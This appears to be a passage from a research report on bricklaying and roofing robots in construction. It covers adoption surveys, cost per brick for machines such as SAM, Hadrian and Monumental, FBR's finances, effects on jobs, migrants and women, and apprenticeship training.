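In *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), a survey of contractors by the Chicago research firm BuiltWorlds, 45 percent of respondents used robots for layout and 35 percent for scanning or documenting finished work. No other use passed 6 percent. About 19 percent used robots selectively and 16 percent regularly, but none had made them a standard part of operations.

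The sample was probably very small. Those percentages all match what 31 respondents would produce, with 14 firms using robots for layout, 11 for scanning and no more than two for anything else. One firm more or less would change a result by three points. The survey supports the broad conclusion that more firms use robots for measuring and recording than for trade work, but it can't show whether bricklaying robots are becoming more common.

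BuiltWorlds' growth figures also conflict. BuiltWorlds (2026) announced that the share of contractors using robots to some degree had risen from 29 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026. A year earlier, Construction Dive had reported from the same series that use had fallen from 65 percent to 46 percent. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) puts the growth at nearly 45 percent, far less than a rise from 29 to 79 percent would be.

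In 2026, 67 percent of respondents had at least tried a robot, up from a reported 46 percent in 2025. The 2026 total includes 19 percent who used robots selectively, 16 percent who used them regularly and 32 percent who had only tried one, up from 12 percent the year before. If these figures are right, use beyond trials barely changed, from 34 to 35 percent, and nearly all of the growth came from firms trying a robot for the first time or going back to trials.

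Contractors in the survey gave accuracy (39 percent) and less manual effort (32 percent) as their main reasons for using robots, while only 16 percent mentioned lower project costs. *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025), a U.S. report covering all industries, found that about half of the businesses with robots wanted to automate work that people did. The contractors' emphasis on accuracy makes sense if most of their robots mark floors and scan buildings.

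Official statistics show less robot use than industry polls do. Spain's national statistics institute, INE, found that 8.9 percent of firms with at least ten employees used any kind of robot. About 38 percent of those used service robots, which work outside factory production, and 10.9 percent of that group used them for construction or repair. That is about one firm in 270 using service robots for construction or repair. The survey covers many industries, so the share among builders may well be higher. Firms didn't have to be interested in robots to take part.

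AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), from the Associated General Contractors of America and the training organisation NCCER, reports that 51 percent of American construction firms expected AI and robotics to have a positive effect on the industry over five years, while 8 percent expected a negative one. When asked where AI would matter most in their own firms, they most often chose office tasks, with 67 percent naming estimating and bidding and 66 percent naming document and contract review.

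Ahmoye expects construction robots to go mainly to firms that specialise in a single trade and to large contractors that control a whole project. Companies in between would wait for others to develop the machines. Masonry and roofing firms are specialised, but most are small and may not have enough long walls or open roofs to keep a robot in regular use.

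## What robot work costs and who has made it pay

A robot costs almost as much idle as it does laying bricks, so its cost per brick depends on how many days a year it works. By contrast, a masonry firm that hires a gang by the job can stop paying it when the job ends. No maker of a bricklaying or roofing robot appears to have published accounts that show a profit on the work, in large part because suitable work is scarce.

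### How makers charge

The simplest arrangement is a sale. Construction Robotics sold SAM for about $400,000. Hadrian would cost far more. FBR has a nonbinding memorandum of understanding with Fraser Lyne Constructions, a builder in New South Wales, that values one machine at A$7.8 million (roughly US$5 million). The builder would owe a 10 percent deposit only after signing a definitive agreement.

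| How the maker earns money | Who pays for idle days | Who pays if the robot is slow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the machine | contractor | contractor | SAM |
| Renting or leasing it | contractor during the rental, maker between rentals | contractor | Renovate's plan for Rufus |
| Selling walls or roofs by area | maker | maker | Hadrian's "Wall as a Service" |
| Working as a brickwork subcontractor | maker | maker | Monumental |

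The last two are similar. A wall service supplies the part of the structure that the robot builds, while a subcontractor takes on all the brickwork, including the work that people still have to do. Either way, the customer pays for finished wall, however long it took.

A firm that charges by the wall loses money on every slow day, while one that sells machines gets its money even if they stand idle. Accepting payment by the wall is therefore a better sign that a maker is confident in its machines than an advertised speed, though a maker with patient investors can absorb losses for quite a while.

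Robot makers can also earn money from things other than bricklaying. Wienerberger sells the blocks that WLTR places, so it could charge little for the robot and profit from the blocks. For a time, FBR built houses with its own money and sold them. It reported A$426,364 from house sales in the second half of 2024, compared with A$167,500 from walls and construction services.

### SAM against a manual crew

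SAM's cost per brick is fairly easy to estimate because its crew resembles a manual one. Suppose the robot lays 2,000 to 3,000 bricks a day with an operator, a tender and one other mason, while a manual crew of two masons and a tender lays 800 to 1,000. Both crews have three people, so output per worker is 667 to 1,000 bricks a day with the robot and 267 to 333 without it.

The median American mason earns $60,800 a year (about $29 an hour), and the median helper, or tender, earns $47,550 (about $23 an hour). Payroll taxes, insurance and benefits might add 30 percent. With those added, an eight-hour day costs the employer $304 for a mason and $238 for a tender, or $846 for a crew of two masons and a tender. If the operator earns a mason's wage, the robot's crew costs the same.

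The manual crew costs 94 cents a brick at 900 bricks a day, while the robot's crew costs 34 cents a brick at 2,500 bricks a day. The robot saves 60 cents a brick, or about $1,500 for each day it lays bricks. This comparison leaves out bricks, mortar and scaffolding because they cost roughly the same for both crews.

Suppose the contractor rents the robot for $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. That would recover SAM's price over five years and leave $40,000 a year for repairs, software and technical support, with nothing for interest. At a saving of $1,500 per laying day, the contractor would break even at 80 laying days a year.

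| Laying days a year | Robot cost per laying day | Total cost per brick, with robot | Mason's hourly wage at which the robot breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $600 | $0.58 | $12 |
| 150 | $800 | $0.66 | $16 |
| 100 | $1,200 | $0.82 | $23 |
| 80 | $1,500 | $0.94 | $29 |
| 50 | $2,400 | $1.30 | $47 |

In the last column, tenders' and operators' pay is assumed to move in step with masons' pay. A firm that can keep the robot working for 150 days would save money even if masons earned little more than half the median. At 50 days, the firm would save money only if masons earned $47 an hour, as some do where union agreements or public contracts set the rate.

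The break-even point depends heavily on the brick counts. It rises to 142 days if the robot lays 2,000 bricks and the manual crew lays 1,000, and falls to 52 days if they lay 3,000 and 800. The higher manual figure is probably fairer for the long, plain walls that robots are given. A second mason behind the arm, to keep up with the joints, would cost another $304 a day and raise the middle estimate from 80 days to 100.

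By this arithmetic, SAM's 83 days of bricklaying at the Poff Federal Building would have covered the robot's cost for the year, even against a manual crew laying 1,000. But a small masonry firm may never win a job of that size.

### Small jobs and short walls

A robot loses some of the year's roughly 250 weekdays to rain, frost, repairs and moves between sites, so a break-even point of 80 days is harder to reach than it sounds.

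Suppose the robot is available for 200 days a year. Each new job costs $2,000 for haulage and takes two days of setting up and packing away, when the crew is paid but lays no bricks. With ten days of laying per job, the robot can do about 17 jobs a year and saves roughly $69,000 after rental. With three days of laying per job, it does 40 jobs and loses $87,000. It breaks even at about five and a half laying days per job, which is 13,500 bricks or 185 square metres of wall. Many single houses have less brickwork than that, but the robot could still pay off on an estate of brick houses if the crew can roll it from one to the next without dismantling it.

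These figures are based on the next job always being ready. Masonry firms have little control over that, because the main contractor decides when the wall behind the brick will be finished and who gets the scaffold.

Short walls reduce the robot's savings as much as short jobs do. British guidance limits fresh brickwork to a height of 1.2 m, so the arm needs 28 metres of wall every day to lay 2,500 bricks. If only 15 metres are ready, it lays about 1,300. The saving over a manual crew then drops from $1,500 a day to less than $400, unless the crew has other work for the rest of the day. At that rate, the robot would need more than 300 laying days a year to pay for itself.

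The problem is worse on roofs. In the earlier example of a ten-square slope, setting up Rufus used up all but about twenty minutes of the labour it saved. At roofers' median pay plus 30 percent, that leaves about $12 to cover the cost of the robot. If Rufus worked three times as fast as a roofer, instead of one and a half times, the same slope would leave about $196. A crew might do two slopes in a day, so the faster machine could plausibly justify a rental of a few hundred dollars a day, while the slower one could justify almost nothing.

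Construction Robotics doesn't appear to have published how many SAMs it sold or rented. Its later business seems to have centred on MULE, its lift assist, which would make financial sense. A lift assist saves much less labour per day than SAM, but it is a simpler machine, and a contractor can use it on almost any job with heavy blocks. A contractor with a run of school and hospital jobs could still have made money with a SAM.

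### Hadrian's price for a wall

Prices for robot-built walls are rarely public, but FBR has disclosed one for its agreement with AMOVEO, a builder in Victoria, Australia. FBR values the two-year minimum of 5,400 square metres at A$400,000 to A$450,000, or A$74 to A$83 a square metre, for walls one block thick, including blocks and adhesive.

The comparable price for manual work is a rough estimate. If blocks cost A$45 a square metre, a gang of two masons and a labourer costs A$1,300 a day, and each mason lays concrete block at the handbook rate of 10 to 13 square metres a day, a manual wall costs about A$96 to A$110 before the subcontractor's overheads and profit. Hadrian's price is about a quarter lower. A builder would notice the saving, although blockwork is a small part of the cost of a house.

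FBR's own cost for the wall can't be worked out from the price. On paper, labour is cheap. At the October 2025 record of 36 square metres an hour, three people would build 288 square metres in an eight-hour shift, or 96 each, compared with 7 to 9 per person in the manual gang. If the Hadrian crew also costs A$1,300 a day, its wages come to less than A$5 a square metre.

The machine is the expensive part. After blocks and wages, the contract price leaves about A$25 to A$34 a square metre, or A$133,000 to A$183,000 over the two years. A machine worth A$7.8 million that lasts ten years has to earn A$1.56 million in the same period, so the AMOVEO minimum would bring in about a tenth of what one Hadrian has to earn. To cover its full cost at this price, the machine would need to build 23,000 to 32,000 square metres of wall a year, or 65 to 90 houses the size of those at Wellard. Each year's output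 would be two to three times as much wall as Hadrian has built so far.

The A$7.8 million presumably includes a profit for FBR, so FBR's own cost is lower and each machine would need to build fewer homes. FBR hopes each machine will build 150 homes a year, which would be enough on these assumptions. AMOVEO may also have got a low price for being the first customer in Victoria.

The minimum order of 5,400 square metres would be enough for about 15 Wellard-sized houses, or more if AMOVEO's homes are smaller. ShareCafe, an Australian finance site, reported that AMOVEO and a partner expected to win contracts for far more, about 200 homes within 12 months, combining Hadrian's walls with factory-built kitchens and bathrooms.

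### FBR's accounts

FBR is listed on the Australian stock exchange and has to publish its finances, so its record is much easier to follow than its competitors'. The company lost A$83 million in the year to June 2025. That included a write-down of A$52.2 million for past spending that FBR no longer thought it was likely to earn back, of which about A$39.5 million was the cost of developing Hadrian. The write-down used no cash, but it reflects FBR's own judgement of its prospects. Its accounts now value its finished Hadrian machines at zero.

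The company then cut its yearly spending from about A$35 million towards a target of A$10 million. Pay for directors and employees fell from A$13.2 million to A$2.9 million. The loss for the year to June 2026 was A$7.7 million. Two-thirds of the improvement came from the much smaller write-down.

Quartr's *FBR (FBR) H2 2025 earnings summary* attributes most of FBR's A$1.31 million revenue in the year to June 2025 to property sales. Revenue fell to A$551,558 the following year, and nearly all of it came from selling American trucks that FBR had bought for the Hadrian programme. It sold the trucks at book value, so it made no profit on them. The full-year revenue figure is identical to the figure for the first six months, so FBR had no revenue in the second half. Research tax refunds of A$5.6 million, ten times the revenue, kept the company going, along with loans and new shares.

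At the end of March 2026, FBR had A$683,000 in the bank, enough for about a month at its rate of spending. A month earlier it had arranged a short-term loan at 2.5 percent interest a week. In February its auditor, Grant Thornton, warned of a material uncertainty that might cast doubt on the company's ability to continue as a going concern, meaning its ability to pay its debts as they fall due. FBR expected its new auditor to repeat the warning in the annual report. By 30 June its cash had fallen to A$27,814.

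In September, FBR's *A$4m Capital Raising to Drive DST and AI Robotics Programs* (2026) announced another A$1.5 million from a sale of shares at 11.5 cents each and a plan to raise A$2.5 million from existing shareholders. Mark Pivac, the chief executive, looked forward to putting Hadrian on building sites in Western Australia "to verify the commercial modelling". After well over a decade of development, the company was still waiting for paid work to test its figures.

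Much of the new money was for Mantis, a welding robot for shipyards and heavy fabricators that uses the same stabilising technology. FBR has a conditional order for one at A$990,000, about an eighth of the Hadrian price, and a shipyard or workshop could give it steadier work than a building site. The company's stock exchange filings, listed on InvestSMART's *FBR Ltd* page, show the shift in emphasis. In late October 2026 FBR announced that it had demonstrated Mantis to Samsung Heavy Industries and received a deposit for one. None of the 25 headlines between 12 October and 23 November mentions Hadrian, though the quarterly cash report filed on 30 October could have included a first paid house.

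By then FBR's shares had fallen to 3.8 cents, a third of their September price. That valued the whole company at about A$7 million, less than the price given in the memorandum for one Hadrian.

FBR's troubles are good evidence that a large outdoor robot is expensive to develop and that builders have been slow to pay for it, but weaker evidence about what a wall costs once the machine exists. A buyer who got a finished Hadrian cheaply, without paying for its development, might make money at AMOVEO's price. Nobody has yet run one on paid work long enough to find out.

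### Monumental and the price of an ordinary wall

Monumental has had more success with investors. In 2026 it raised US$32 million in a round led by the Californian venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, and earlier backers Plural and Hummingbird also took part, according to Scottish Construction Now's *And finally… brick by brick*. That is about 12 times what FBR set out to raise in September.

Monumental works as a subcontractor and charges about what a human gang charges, so its customers risk little by trying it. They need no capital, no trained operator and no plan for days when the robot has no work. This probably explains much of why Monumental has built on so many more sites than FBR. Its robots are also small, so an idle one costs less than an idle Hadrian.

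However, charging the same as a human gang also limits Monumental's income. The company finished about 50 homes in the three months to July 2026. If each home would have taken two bricklayers and a labourer a week or two, at €40 an hour per person, those homes brought in roughly €240,000 to €480,000. Spread over about 50 teams of three robots, that is €5,000 to €10,000 per team for the quarter, which would barely pay for an operator, let alone engineers and new robots.

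This estimate leaves out Monumental's larger buildings, and income per team could rise quickly. A team that finished a home every two weeks would earn more than six times as much with the same machines. An operator who looks after three teams also costs a third as much per wall as an operator who looks after one.

The funding round doesn't show whether this will happen, because investors bought a share of what Monumental might earn with a much larger fleet and can accept years of losses until then. The company has shown that contractors will pay the going rate for robot-laid brick and hire it again.

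## Whether robots cost construction workers their jobs

A brief search of web pages and news reports found no case that named a firm, gave a date and counted the bricklayers let go because of robots, which would be the clearest evidence of job losses. The search didn't cover roofers, but the roofing robot Rufus has shingled so few roofs that a layoff there would be surprising. The lack of cases is weak evidence that robots are harmless to jobs, because the machines have done very little work so far.

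### Layoffs and crew sizes on record

Predictions of layoffs are much easier to find than reports of them. Recruiter's *Invasion of the (robot) bricklayers* (2017), a short item in a British recruitment magazine, repeated a newspaper report that British bricklayers could lose work to SAM "in a matter of months". Nine years later, Monumental's robots and WLTR have both worked on British sites, and no resulting layoffs seem to have been reported.

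Nobody appears to have published a comparison of bricklaying crew sizes on similar jobs with and without a robot. The best counts come from other tasks. In Singapore, Ng interviewed the founder of Seng Soon Huat, a painting subcontractor that began using robots in 2025. One of its workers now oversees three painting robots and does work that the firm used to give to six people. Liftbot, a scaffold hoist, needed four workers for work that took a human chain of ten. Both counts came from people with a stake in the robots, and neither shows what happened to the workers who were no longer needed. They may have moved to the next job.

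Robot companies also hire. Monumental employs 130 people, according to IO+, including engineers, software developers and the operators who go to the sites. That is probably more people than its robots have replaced. It completed about 50 homes in the three months to July 2026. If a gang of three would have needed a week or two for each, the whole fleet did the work of 12 to 23 full-time bricklayers and labourers, and the company's own operators offset some of that. But few of the engineers are likely to be former bricklayers.

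The same calculation can be done for the other machines. A mason laying ten square metres a day would take about 25 years to match WLTR's 55,000 square metres. Hadrian's lifetime total, much of it built in tests, adds about five years, SAM's share of the Poff Federal Building a little over two, and Monumental's homes between six and 13. The total is about 40 to 45 years of work for one person, which the 74,100 brickmasons in the United States do in about an hour. It omits SAM's other jobs and Monumental's larger buildings, but even ten times as much work would not show up in employment statistics.

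Robots could also reduce jobs without layoffs, because a firm with a robot can choose not to replace a worker who quits. Federal forecasters expect about 4,100 openings a year for American brickmasons, equal to 5.5 percent of the trade, mostly to replace people who leave.

Ordinary turnover would hide a small effect of robots on jobs. American construction employers recorded about 262,000 separations in May 2026 alone, including quits, retirements and job losses, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction* page. In the survey by AGC, the contractors' trade group, 37 percent of contractors said they had cut their headcount by at least 5 percent over the past year. AGC attributed the cuts to softer demand. An employer who laid off two masons in such a year would have little reason to mention a robot, even if one had contributed to the decision.

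*AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group in which 11 percent of North American construction respondents had reduced headcount because of AI, while 18 percent had added staff in certain areas. More had reorganised teams (46 percent) or retrained employees (38 percent). The survey counts firms instead of jobs, so one large cut could outweigh several small additions. It also covers AI in general, which contractors expect to matter most in office work such as estimating, so the results are weak evidence about bricklayers' jobs.

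### Two opposing forces

Robots take hours of work away from masons and tenders, but they may add some back if walls become cheaper or more are built. A worked example shows how many hours they would have to add to make up for the loss.

If robots cut the hours per wall by 30 percent, builders would need to order 43 percent more walls to keep total hours the same, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43.

How much more they order depends on the price. The following figures are assumptions chosen to show the mechanism:

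- The brickwork accounts for 5 percent of the price of a new house, and labour is half the cost of the brickwork.
- The robot itself costs nothing, and the builder passes the whole saving on to the buyer. Both assumptions favour the workers.
- When houses become 1 percent cheaper, buyers order 0.5 percent more of them. Economists call this a price elasticity of 0.5, which is a weak response.

Cutting bricklaying labour by 30 percent makes the brickwork 15 percent cheaper and the house 0.75 percent cheaper. Buyers then order about 0.4 percent more houses. For every 100 hours of bricklaying before the robot, there are now 0.7 × 100.4 = 70.3 hours, 0.3 more than if demand had not grown.

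The assumptions could be far off without changing this result. Even if the brickwork were free, the house would be only 5 percent cheaper and buyers would order 2.5 percent more houses. A small cut in hours per wall raises total hours only if the elasticity times bricklaying labour's share of the house price exceeds one. With a share of 2.5 percent, the elasticity would have to exceed 40.

The result of this calculation changes if builders can switch to brick from materials such as timber cladding or render, or if they already have homes waiting for bricklayers.

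| What happens when hours per wall fall 30% | Extra brickwork ordered | Change in total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Only house buyers respond, as above | 0.4% | −30% |
| Brickwork is 10% of the price and buyers respond twice as strongly | 1.5% | −29% |
| Builders switch to brick, ordering 1.5% more for each 1% fall in its price | 22.5% | −14% |
| A backlog absorbs everything the crews can build | 43% | none |

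Robot makers are usually thinking of places with a backlog of building work. Monumental's supporters cite figures showing that the Netherlands needs 100,000 homes a year but has only enough workers to build 60,000. If every building trade needed 30 percent fewer hours, the same workers could build about 86,000 homes, and there would still be enough work for all of them. Jobs would start to fall only once the hours per home had dropped by more than 40 percent.

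But the robots only lay brick. The other trades would still need as many hours as before, and planning permission and land also limit building, so faster bricklaying alone would add far fewer homes. Any backlog also runs out eventually, and then the first row of the table applies again.

The saving may not reach the buyer either. Monumental charges about what a human crew charges, so its robots don't make a house cheaper. They can add to the number of homes only where a contractor couldn't find a crew, and elsewhere they take work that a crew was available to do.

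A firm that buys a robot can still grow. Todd Berich, the Colorado contractor who bought SAM to stop turning customers away, could reasonably expect to keep all his masons busy. But if total brickwork in the area hardly rises, some of his extra work would otherwise have gone to other firms, and the masons who lose work would be at a company that never bought a robot. Anyone who counted jobs only at firms with robots would miss those losses and conclude that robots create jobs.

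### What happened to Dutch workers

Economists have found this pattern among companies that bought industrial robots. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) uses Dutch tax, trade and survey records to follow firms and individual employees from 2009 to 2020. It counts a firm as a robot adopter once the firm has imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots in total, a low threshold that excludes installation and programming costs. Only 218 of 46,914 firms qualified, but they were large and employed nearly 7 percent of the workers.

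Firms that adopted robots increased their output by about 15 percent and their employment by about 4 percent compared with similar firms. But hours worked at competitors without robots fell by about 6 percent when the share of the industry's sales made by robot adopters rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between firms).

The researchers then used three measures to separate workers whose tasks a robot could take over from everyone else: whether they had a routine blue-collar job, whether their job involved tasks that robots are known to do, such as welding or painting, and their level of education. All three gave similar results. After a firm adopted robots, the hourly wages of routine blue-collar workers fell by about 5 percent relative to those of comparable workers elsewhere, while their colleagues' wages rose by about 3 percent.

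Much of this difference existed before the firms bought robots, because they already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots couldn't do. To remove this effect, Acemoglu and colleagues compared each worker with the same worker at other times. They say this roughly halves the estimates, which is right for the gains, but the losses shrink more. For routine blue-collar workers, the wage loss falls from 5.4 percent to about 1 percent, which is too small and imprecise to distinguish from zero.

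Comparing people within the same firm in the same year gives a more precise result. Wages for the directly affected group fell behind those of their colleagues by 2.3 to 3.4 percent, depending on how the researchers defined the group. They also worked about 3 percent fewer hours, and their personal income fell by about 1.5 percent, or €675 a year for someone earning €45,000. The others gained about 1.5 percent.

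That is a modest loss, far smaller than the 32 percent pay cut that the 2018 forecast for American construction assumed for displaced workers. But the Dutch estimate is an average over everyone in the affected jobs, most of whom kept them, so it could include a few very large losses. Women and workers aged 55 or over fared worse than average.

Some workers at competing firms may have fared even worse. The researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot adoption by competitors lowered the personal income of directly affected workers by about 4.6 percent. It raised the wages of other employees at the same firms by about 3 percent, probably because the firms with robots were trying to hire people like them.

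An older and better-known study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, found worse effects for workers. *The Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment Occupations* (Marukyan, 2025) summarises the study as finding that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.42 percent. If 60 percent of adults have jobs, 1,000 workers correspond to about 1,670 adults, so that implies a loss of roughly three jobs per robot. Research on Germany found smaller losses in manufacturing, and growth in other industries made up for them.

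### How far factory results apply to building sites

The Dutch sample includes construction firms, but nearly all the robot adopters were in other industries, mainly manufacturing. The data would also miss most of what is now happening in Dutch bricklaying. Monumental assembles its robots in-house, so they wouldn't appear in the import records as robots. The tax records leave out the self-employed, including many people in the building trades.

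The American study is even less informative about masons, because the robots it covers were mostly in factories and its main data end eight years before SAM's launch. Rodgers, Liu and colleagues still cite it in *Women in the Construction Industry* for the claim that new technology has reduced construction employment because robots outperform people at tasks such as welding and bricklaying.

Job losses may be smaller on building sites than in factories, partly because the robots there do much less work. A factory robot can run in the same place for most of the year. By the estimate above, Monumental's fleet did one full-time job's worth of bricklaying for every seven to 13 robots, compared with a loss of three jobs for each American factory robot. The work done per robot should rise quickly if Monumental keeps its fleet busier.

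Job losses in construction could also be larger. Acemoglu and colleagues found no clear effect on whether the affected workers kept their jobs, and they suggest that strict Dutch rules on dismissal are part of the explanation. Those rules do little to protect a crew hired job by job, because a contractor who needs three bricklayers instead of five can hire fewer for the next house without dismissing anyone.

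The most useful lesson for bricklaying is probably that robots affect workers differently depending on their tasks. Robots are suited to laying long straight runs, so masons who mostly do that are more at risk. Masons who build corners, set lintels and read drawings could earn more if robots increase the number of walls built. On a small crew the same mason often does both kinds of work, but large jobs divide the work more, so the wage gap between the two groups could widen there. Tenders are in a weak position because robots that carry bricks and mortar do most of their work. In roofing, the equivalent split is between workers who nail full shingles all day and those who can flash a chimney.

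### Is there really a shortage?

The American market for construction workers was fairly tight in 2026. The industry had about 330,000 unfilled jobs in May, roughly 4 percent of its positions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. June was the third month in a row in which vacancies were higher than a year earlier, though Phillips (2026), in *Construction job openings rose in June as contractors felt staffing woes*, cautions that this may not reflect more building work. By September only 3.5 percent of construction workers were unemployed and hourly wages were up 4.3 percent, more than in the labour market as a whole, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026).

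In the AGC survey, 87 percent of firms had openings for hourly craft workers, and half of those firms said the openings were harder to fill than a year earlier. Shortages of their own or their subcontractors' staff had delayed projects for 42 percent of firms.

AGC represents employers and lobbies for training money and for legal ways to hire foreign workers, so it benefits from showing a severe shortage. Some figures in its survey suggest a less severe one. More firms had cut their headcount substantially than had increased it substantially (37 against 34 percent), and the share delayed by a lack of workers had slipped from 45 percent the year before. Much of the hiring pressure comes from data centres, which mainly need trades such as electricians. AGC's analysis lists electricians, mechanics and concrete workers among the hardest people to find, but has no figure for bricklayers or roofers.

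Pay doesn't show that masons are especially scarce either. American masonry workers, a group that includes people who finish concrete, earned a median of $28.02 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Carpenters earned $29.31 and electricians $29.71. If contractors were especially short of masons, they would presumably pay them more than carpenters.

None of these figures covers the Netherlands or Britain, where most site robots that lay small bricks are working. US evidence can show that the shortage argument is plausible for an American buyer, but it can't confirm what Monumental's founders say about their own customers.

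#### Retirement and people who leave

Retirement is a common explanation for the shortage. Nearly one-fifth of American construction workers are over 55, according to Fortune (2026), and training their replacements takes years. If the same share of brickmasons is over 55 and all of them retire within ten years, about 1,500 will leave annually. That is little more than a third of the 4,100 yearly openings. A few openings come from growth, but most must come from people who leave the trade before retirement.

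In the AGC survey, 83 percent of firms had lost some new field workers within 90 days. The firms most often blamed a mismatch between recruits' expectations and the actual job, followed by the job's physical demands. Alter, who calls bricklaying "a terrible job", cites a study that found 105 overexertion injuries requiring days off work per 10,000 full-time masonry workers, compared with 69 across construction.

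#### Low pay by another name

An economist might object that a shortage only means employers are offering too little. The length of the shortage supports this objection, since Rodgers and colleagues trace American construction's lack of skilled workers back to the 1980s. Training delays can explain a few bad years, but employers had four decades to raise pay and train people.

In the AGC survey, 55 percent of employers said they had raised base pay for craft workers by more than the year before. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that wages and salaries in private construction rose 3.1 percent in the year to March 2026, down from 4.3 percent in the year to December.

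Better pay and conditions would largely solve the shortage of bricklayers in the long run, but they don't help a contractor who needs a wall next month. It takes years to become a good bricklayer, so a higher wage this year mostly moves masons from one site to another. Robots can fill the gap during those years. But if they weaken bricklayers' bargaining power, employers may never offer the pay and conditions needed to recruit enough people.

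A labor shortage can also end quickly when demand for building falls. Rodgers and colleagues write that American construction lost nearly two million workers between 2007 and 2011, and by 2018 most firms were complaining that they couldn't hire. A firm that bought a robot during a shortage would still own it in a slump, with the purchase price already spent. By the earlier estimate, SAM's crew costs little more than a third as much in wages per brick as a manual crew, so the firm would save money by giving the robot whatever long walls were left and cutting the manual crew. The robots have yet to go through a deep building recession, so there is no record of which workers firms would keep.

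### Singapore's plan to need fewer migrants

Singapore is unusually open about wanting robots to reduce its need for construction workers. Ng reports that nearly four in five of the 566,800 people in its construction sector in December 2025 were non-residents. Few locals want the jobs, and contractors pay a levy on foreign workers, pay to house and transport them, and compete with other countries to recruit them.

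Public agencies in Singapore are using their own building projects to promote the use of robots. JTC Corporation, which develops industrial land, has required robots in its construction tenders since late 2025. The Housing Board, which builds most of the country's homes, says it will use them on 16 of the 31 projects it has tendered since 2025 in its main programme for new flats. A spokesperson said the aim was to raise productivity and rely less on manpower.

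Singapore had virtually no robots on building sites in 2022, and they are now on only about 5 percent of its larger projects. Painting robots, among the most common, cost at least $80,000 each. Andy Lu of the Singapore Contractors Association told Ng that many firms hesitate to spend that much on unproven machines.

The founder of Seng Soon Huat, the painting subcontractor, hopes eventually to have one local worker managing five robots, in place of one foreign worker managing three. One Singaporean would then have replaced a gang of six migrant painters. Local employment statistics would show one job gained and none lost, because the six painters were not residents.

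The people who lose work would mostly live outside Singapore. A firm can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by not renewing migrants' permits when they expire or by recruiting fewer people the next year. The workers who lose out may never have left home, so a study of layoffs in Singapore wouldn't count them. Officials can fairly reply that robots spare people hot and dangerous work, but a painter who would have chosen that work for the pay is still worse off without it.

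The United States has no comparable plan, but it could see a similar effect. Ken Simonson, AGC's chief economist, told ACHR News that 35 percent of construction craft workers in the country were born abroad, about double the share in the whole workforce. In states such as California and Texas, the share is half or more. Immigration enforcement is already reducing the supply of workers. In the AGC survey, 16 percent of firms said their subcontractors had lost workers because of it, and 12 percent said workers had left or failed to turn up.

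If contractors replace missing migrant crews with robots, workers admitted by a later government might find that robots have taken some of the jobs. This is still speculative for American bricklaying, where hardly any robots are in use.

### Whether assistive robots could bring in more women

Robots could also change who is able to do the work. In their latest count, Rodgers and colleagues found that women held 4.2 percent of American construction trade jobs, up from 2.5 percent two decades earlier. They asked whether that share could be raised by exoskeletons, which are wearable robotic frames or suits that support the body during lifting or overhead work.

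One study used two American datasets. The first was a 2014 survey of about 20,000 working-age people, 1,001 of them in construction, which recorded difficulties with lifting, reaching, kneeling and similar movements. Being a woman and having such a difficulty were each associated with lower employment and pay, and both gaps were larger in construction than in other industries. The second combined census data with federal ratings of the physical abilities each occupation requires. Construction occupations that demand more physical ability tend to have fewer women.

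The researchers conclude that wearable robots could help to close the gaps, but they describe their regression estimates as an upper limit on what the devices could achieve. This caution is sensible because the data can't separate strength from the other things that keep women out of the heaviest trades. Their review of earlier research lists harassment, biased recruitment, conflict with childcare and poor access to apprenticeships, none of which an exoskeleton addresses.

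The devices have had little testing on women. Designers have based most of them on men's bodies, which affects how the frame fits and where the weight falls. In one study that Rodgers and colleagues cite, a wearable suit reduced back muscle fatigue for five of six people, but only two of the six were women. Cost is another obstacle, as the wearable frame in the students' comparison of ten site robots made the work 73 percent more expensive.

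The research doesn't cover robots that lay bricks or shingles. The same reasoning would apply to them, perhaps more strongly, since running the bricklaying robot SAM from a control panel takes less strength than laying 500 bricks. But the crew still includes a tender who loads bricks all day, and a firm may give the operator's job to a mason who already works there. Nobody seems to have counted how many operators are women.

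Automation could also remove jobs that women in construction already have. In the United States, women hold almost 46 percent of the industry's clerical and support positions, a far larger share than they hold in the trades. Contractors expect AI to matter most in the office, so over the next few years software may well change more women's jobs in construction than robots on job sites will.

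## How apprentices learn when a robot does the repetitive work

Most people who enter bricklaying or roofing learn the job on site, from workers who already do it. Robots could disrupt this training even if nobody loses a job, because beginners need a lot of practice on the easy work that robots do best.

### Apprenticeships in the United States and Germany

In January 2024 the US Department of Labor approved a model bricklaying apprenticeship proposed by the Mason Contractors Association of America. It lasts 2.25 to 3 years and includes 4,500 to 6,000 hours of work on site and 432 hours of classes, according to the Office of Apprenticeship's *National Guidelines for Apprenticeship Standards for Mason Contractors Association of America (MCAA)* (2024). There is one journeyman for each apprentice. Apprentices earn half a journeyman's wage in the first half of the term and three-quarters in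 the second.

Apprentices spend 1,500 to 2,000 hours, a third of their time on site, laying bricks and blocks, spreading mortar and tooling joints. They spend roughly 500 to 650 hours on each of foundations, load-bearing walls, veneer, and special work such as arches and fireplaces. Classes start with tools, mortar and basic laying, then cover drawings and bond patterns, then openings, and finally work at height, stone and estimating. Equipment classes cover scaffolding, mixers, grout pumps and saws, but not robots.

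Programmes run jointly by unions and employers can take longer. The Office of Apprenticeship (2016) listed terms from three years and 4,500 hours to four years and 8,000 hours. Local bargaining agreements set the exact length, which depends partly on the weather and the amount of work available.

German bricklayers split their three years of training between a building firm, a vocational school and a training centre shared by many firms. New rules for 19 construction occupations took effect on 1 August 2026, according to DIHK's *Construction Trades Modernised*. BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, drew them up with ministries, employers and unions. Training still moves from the general to the specific, and the first year includes content common across the trades, as Schäfer explains in *Bauwirtschaft*.

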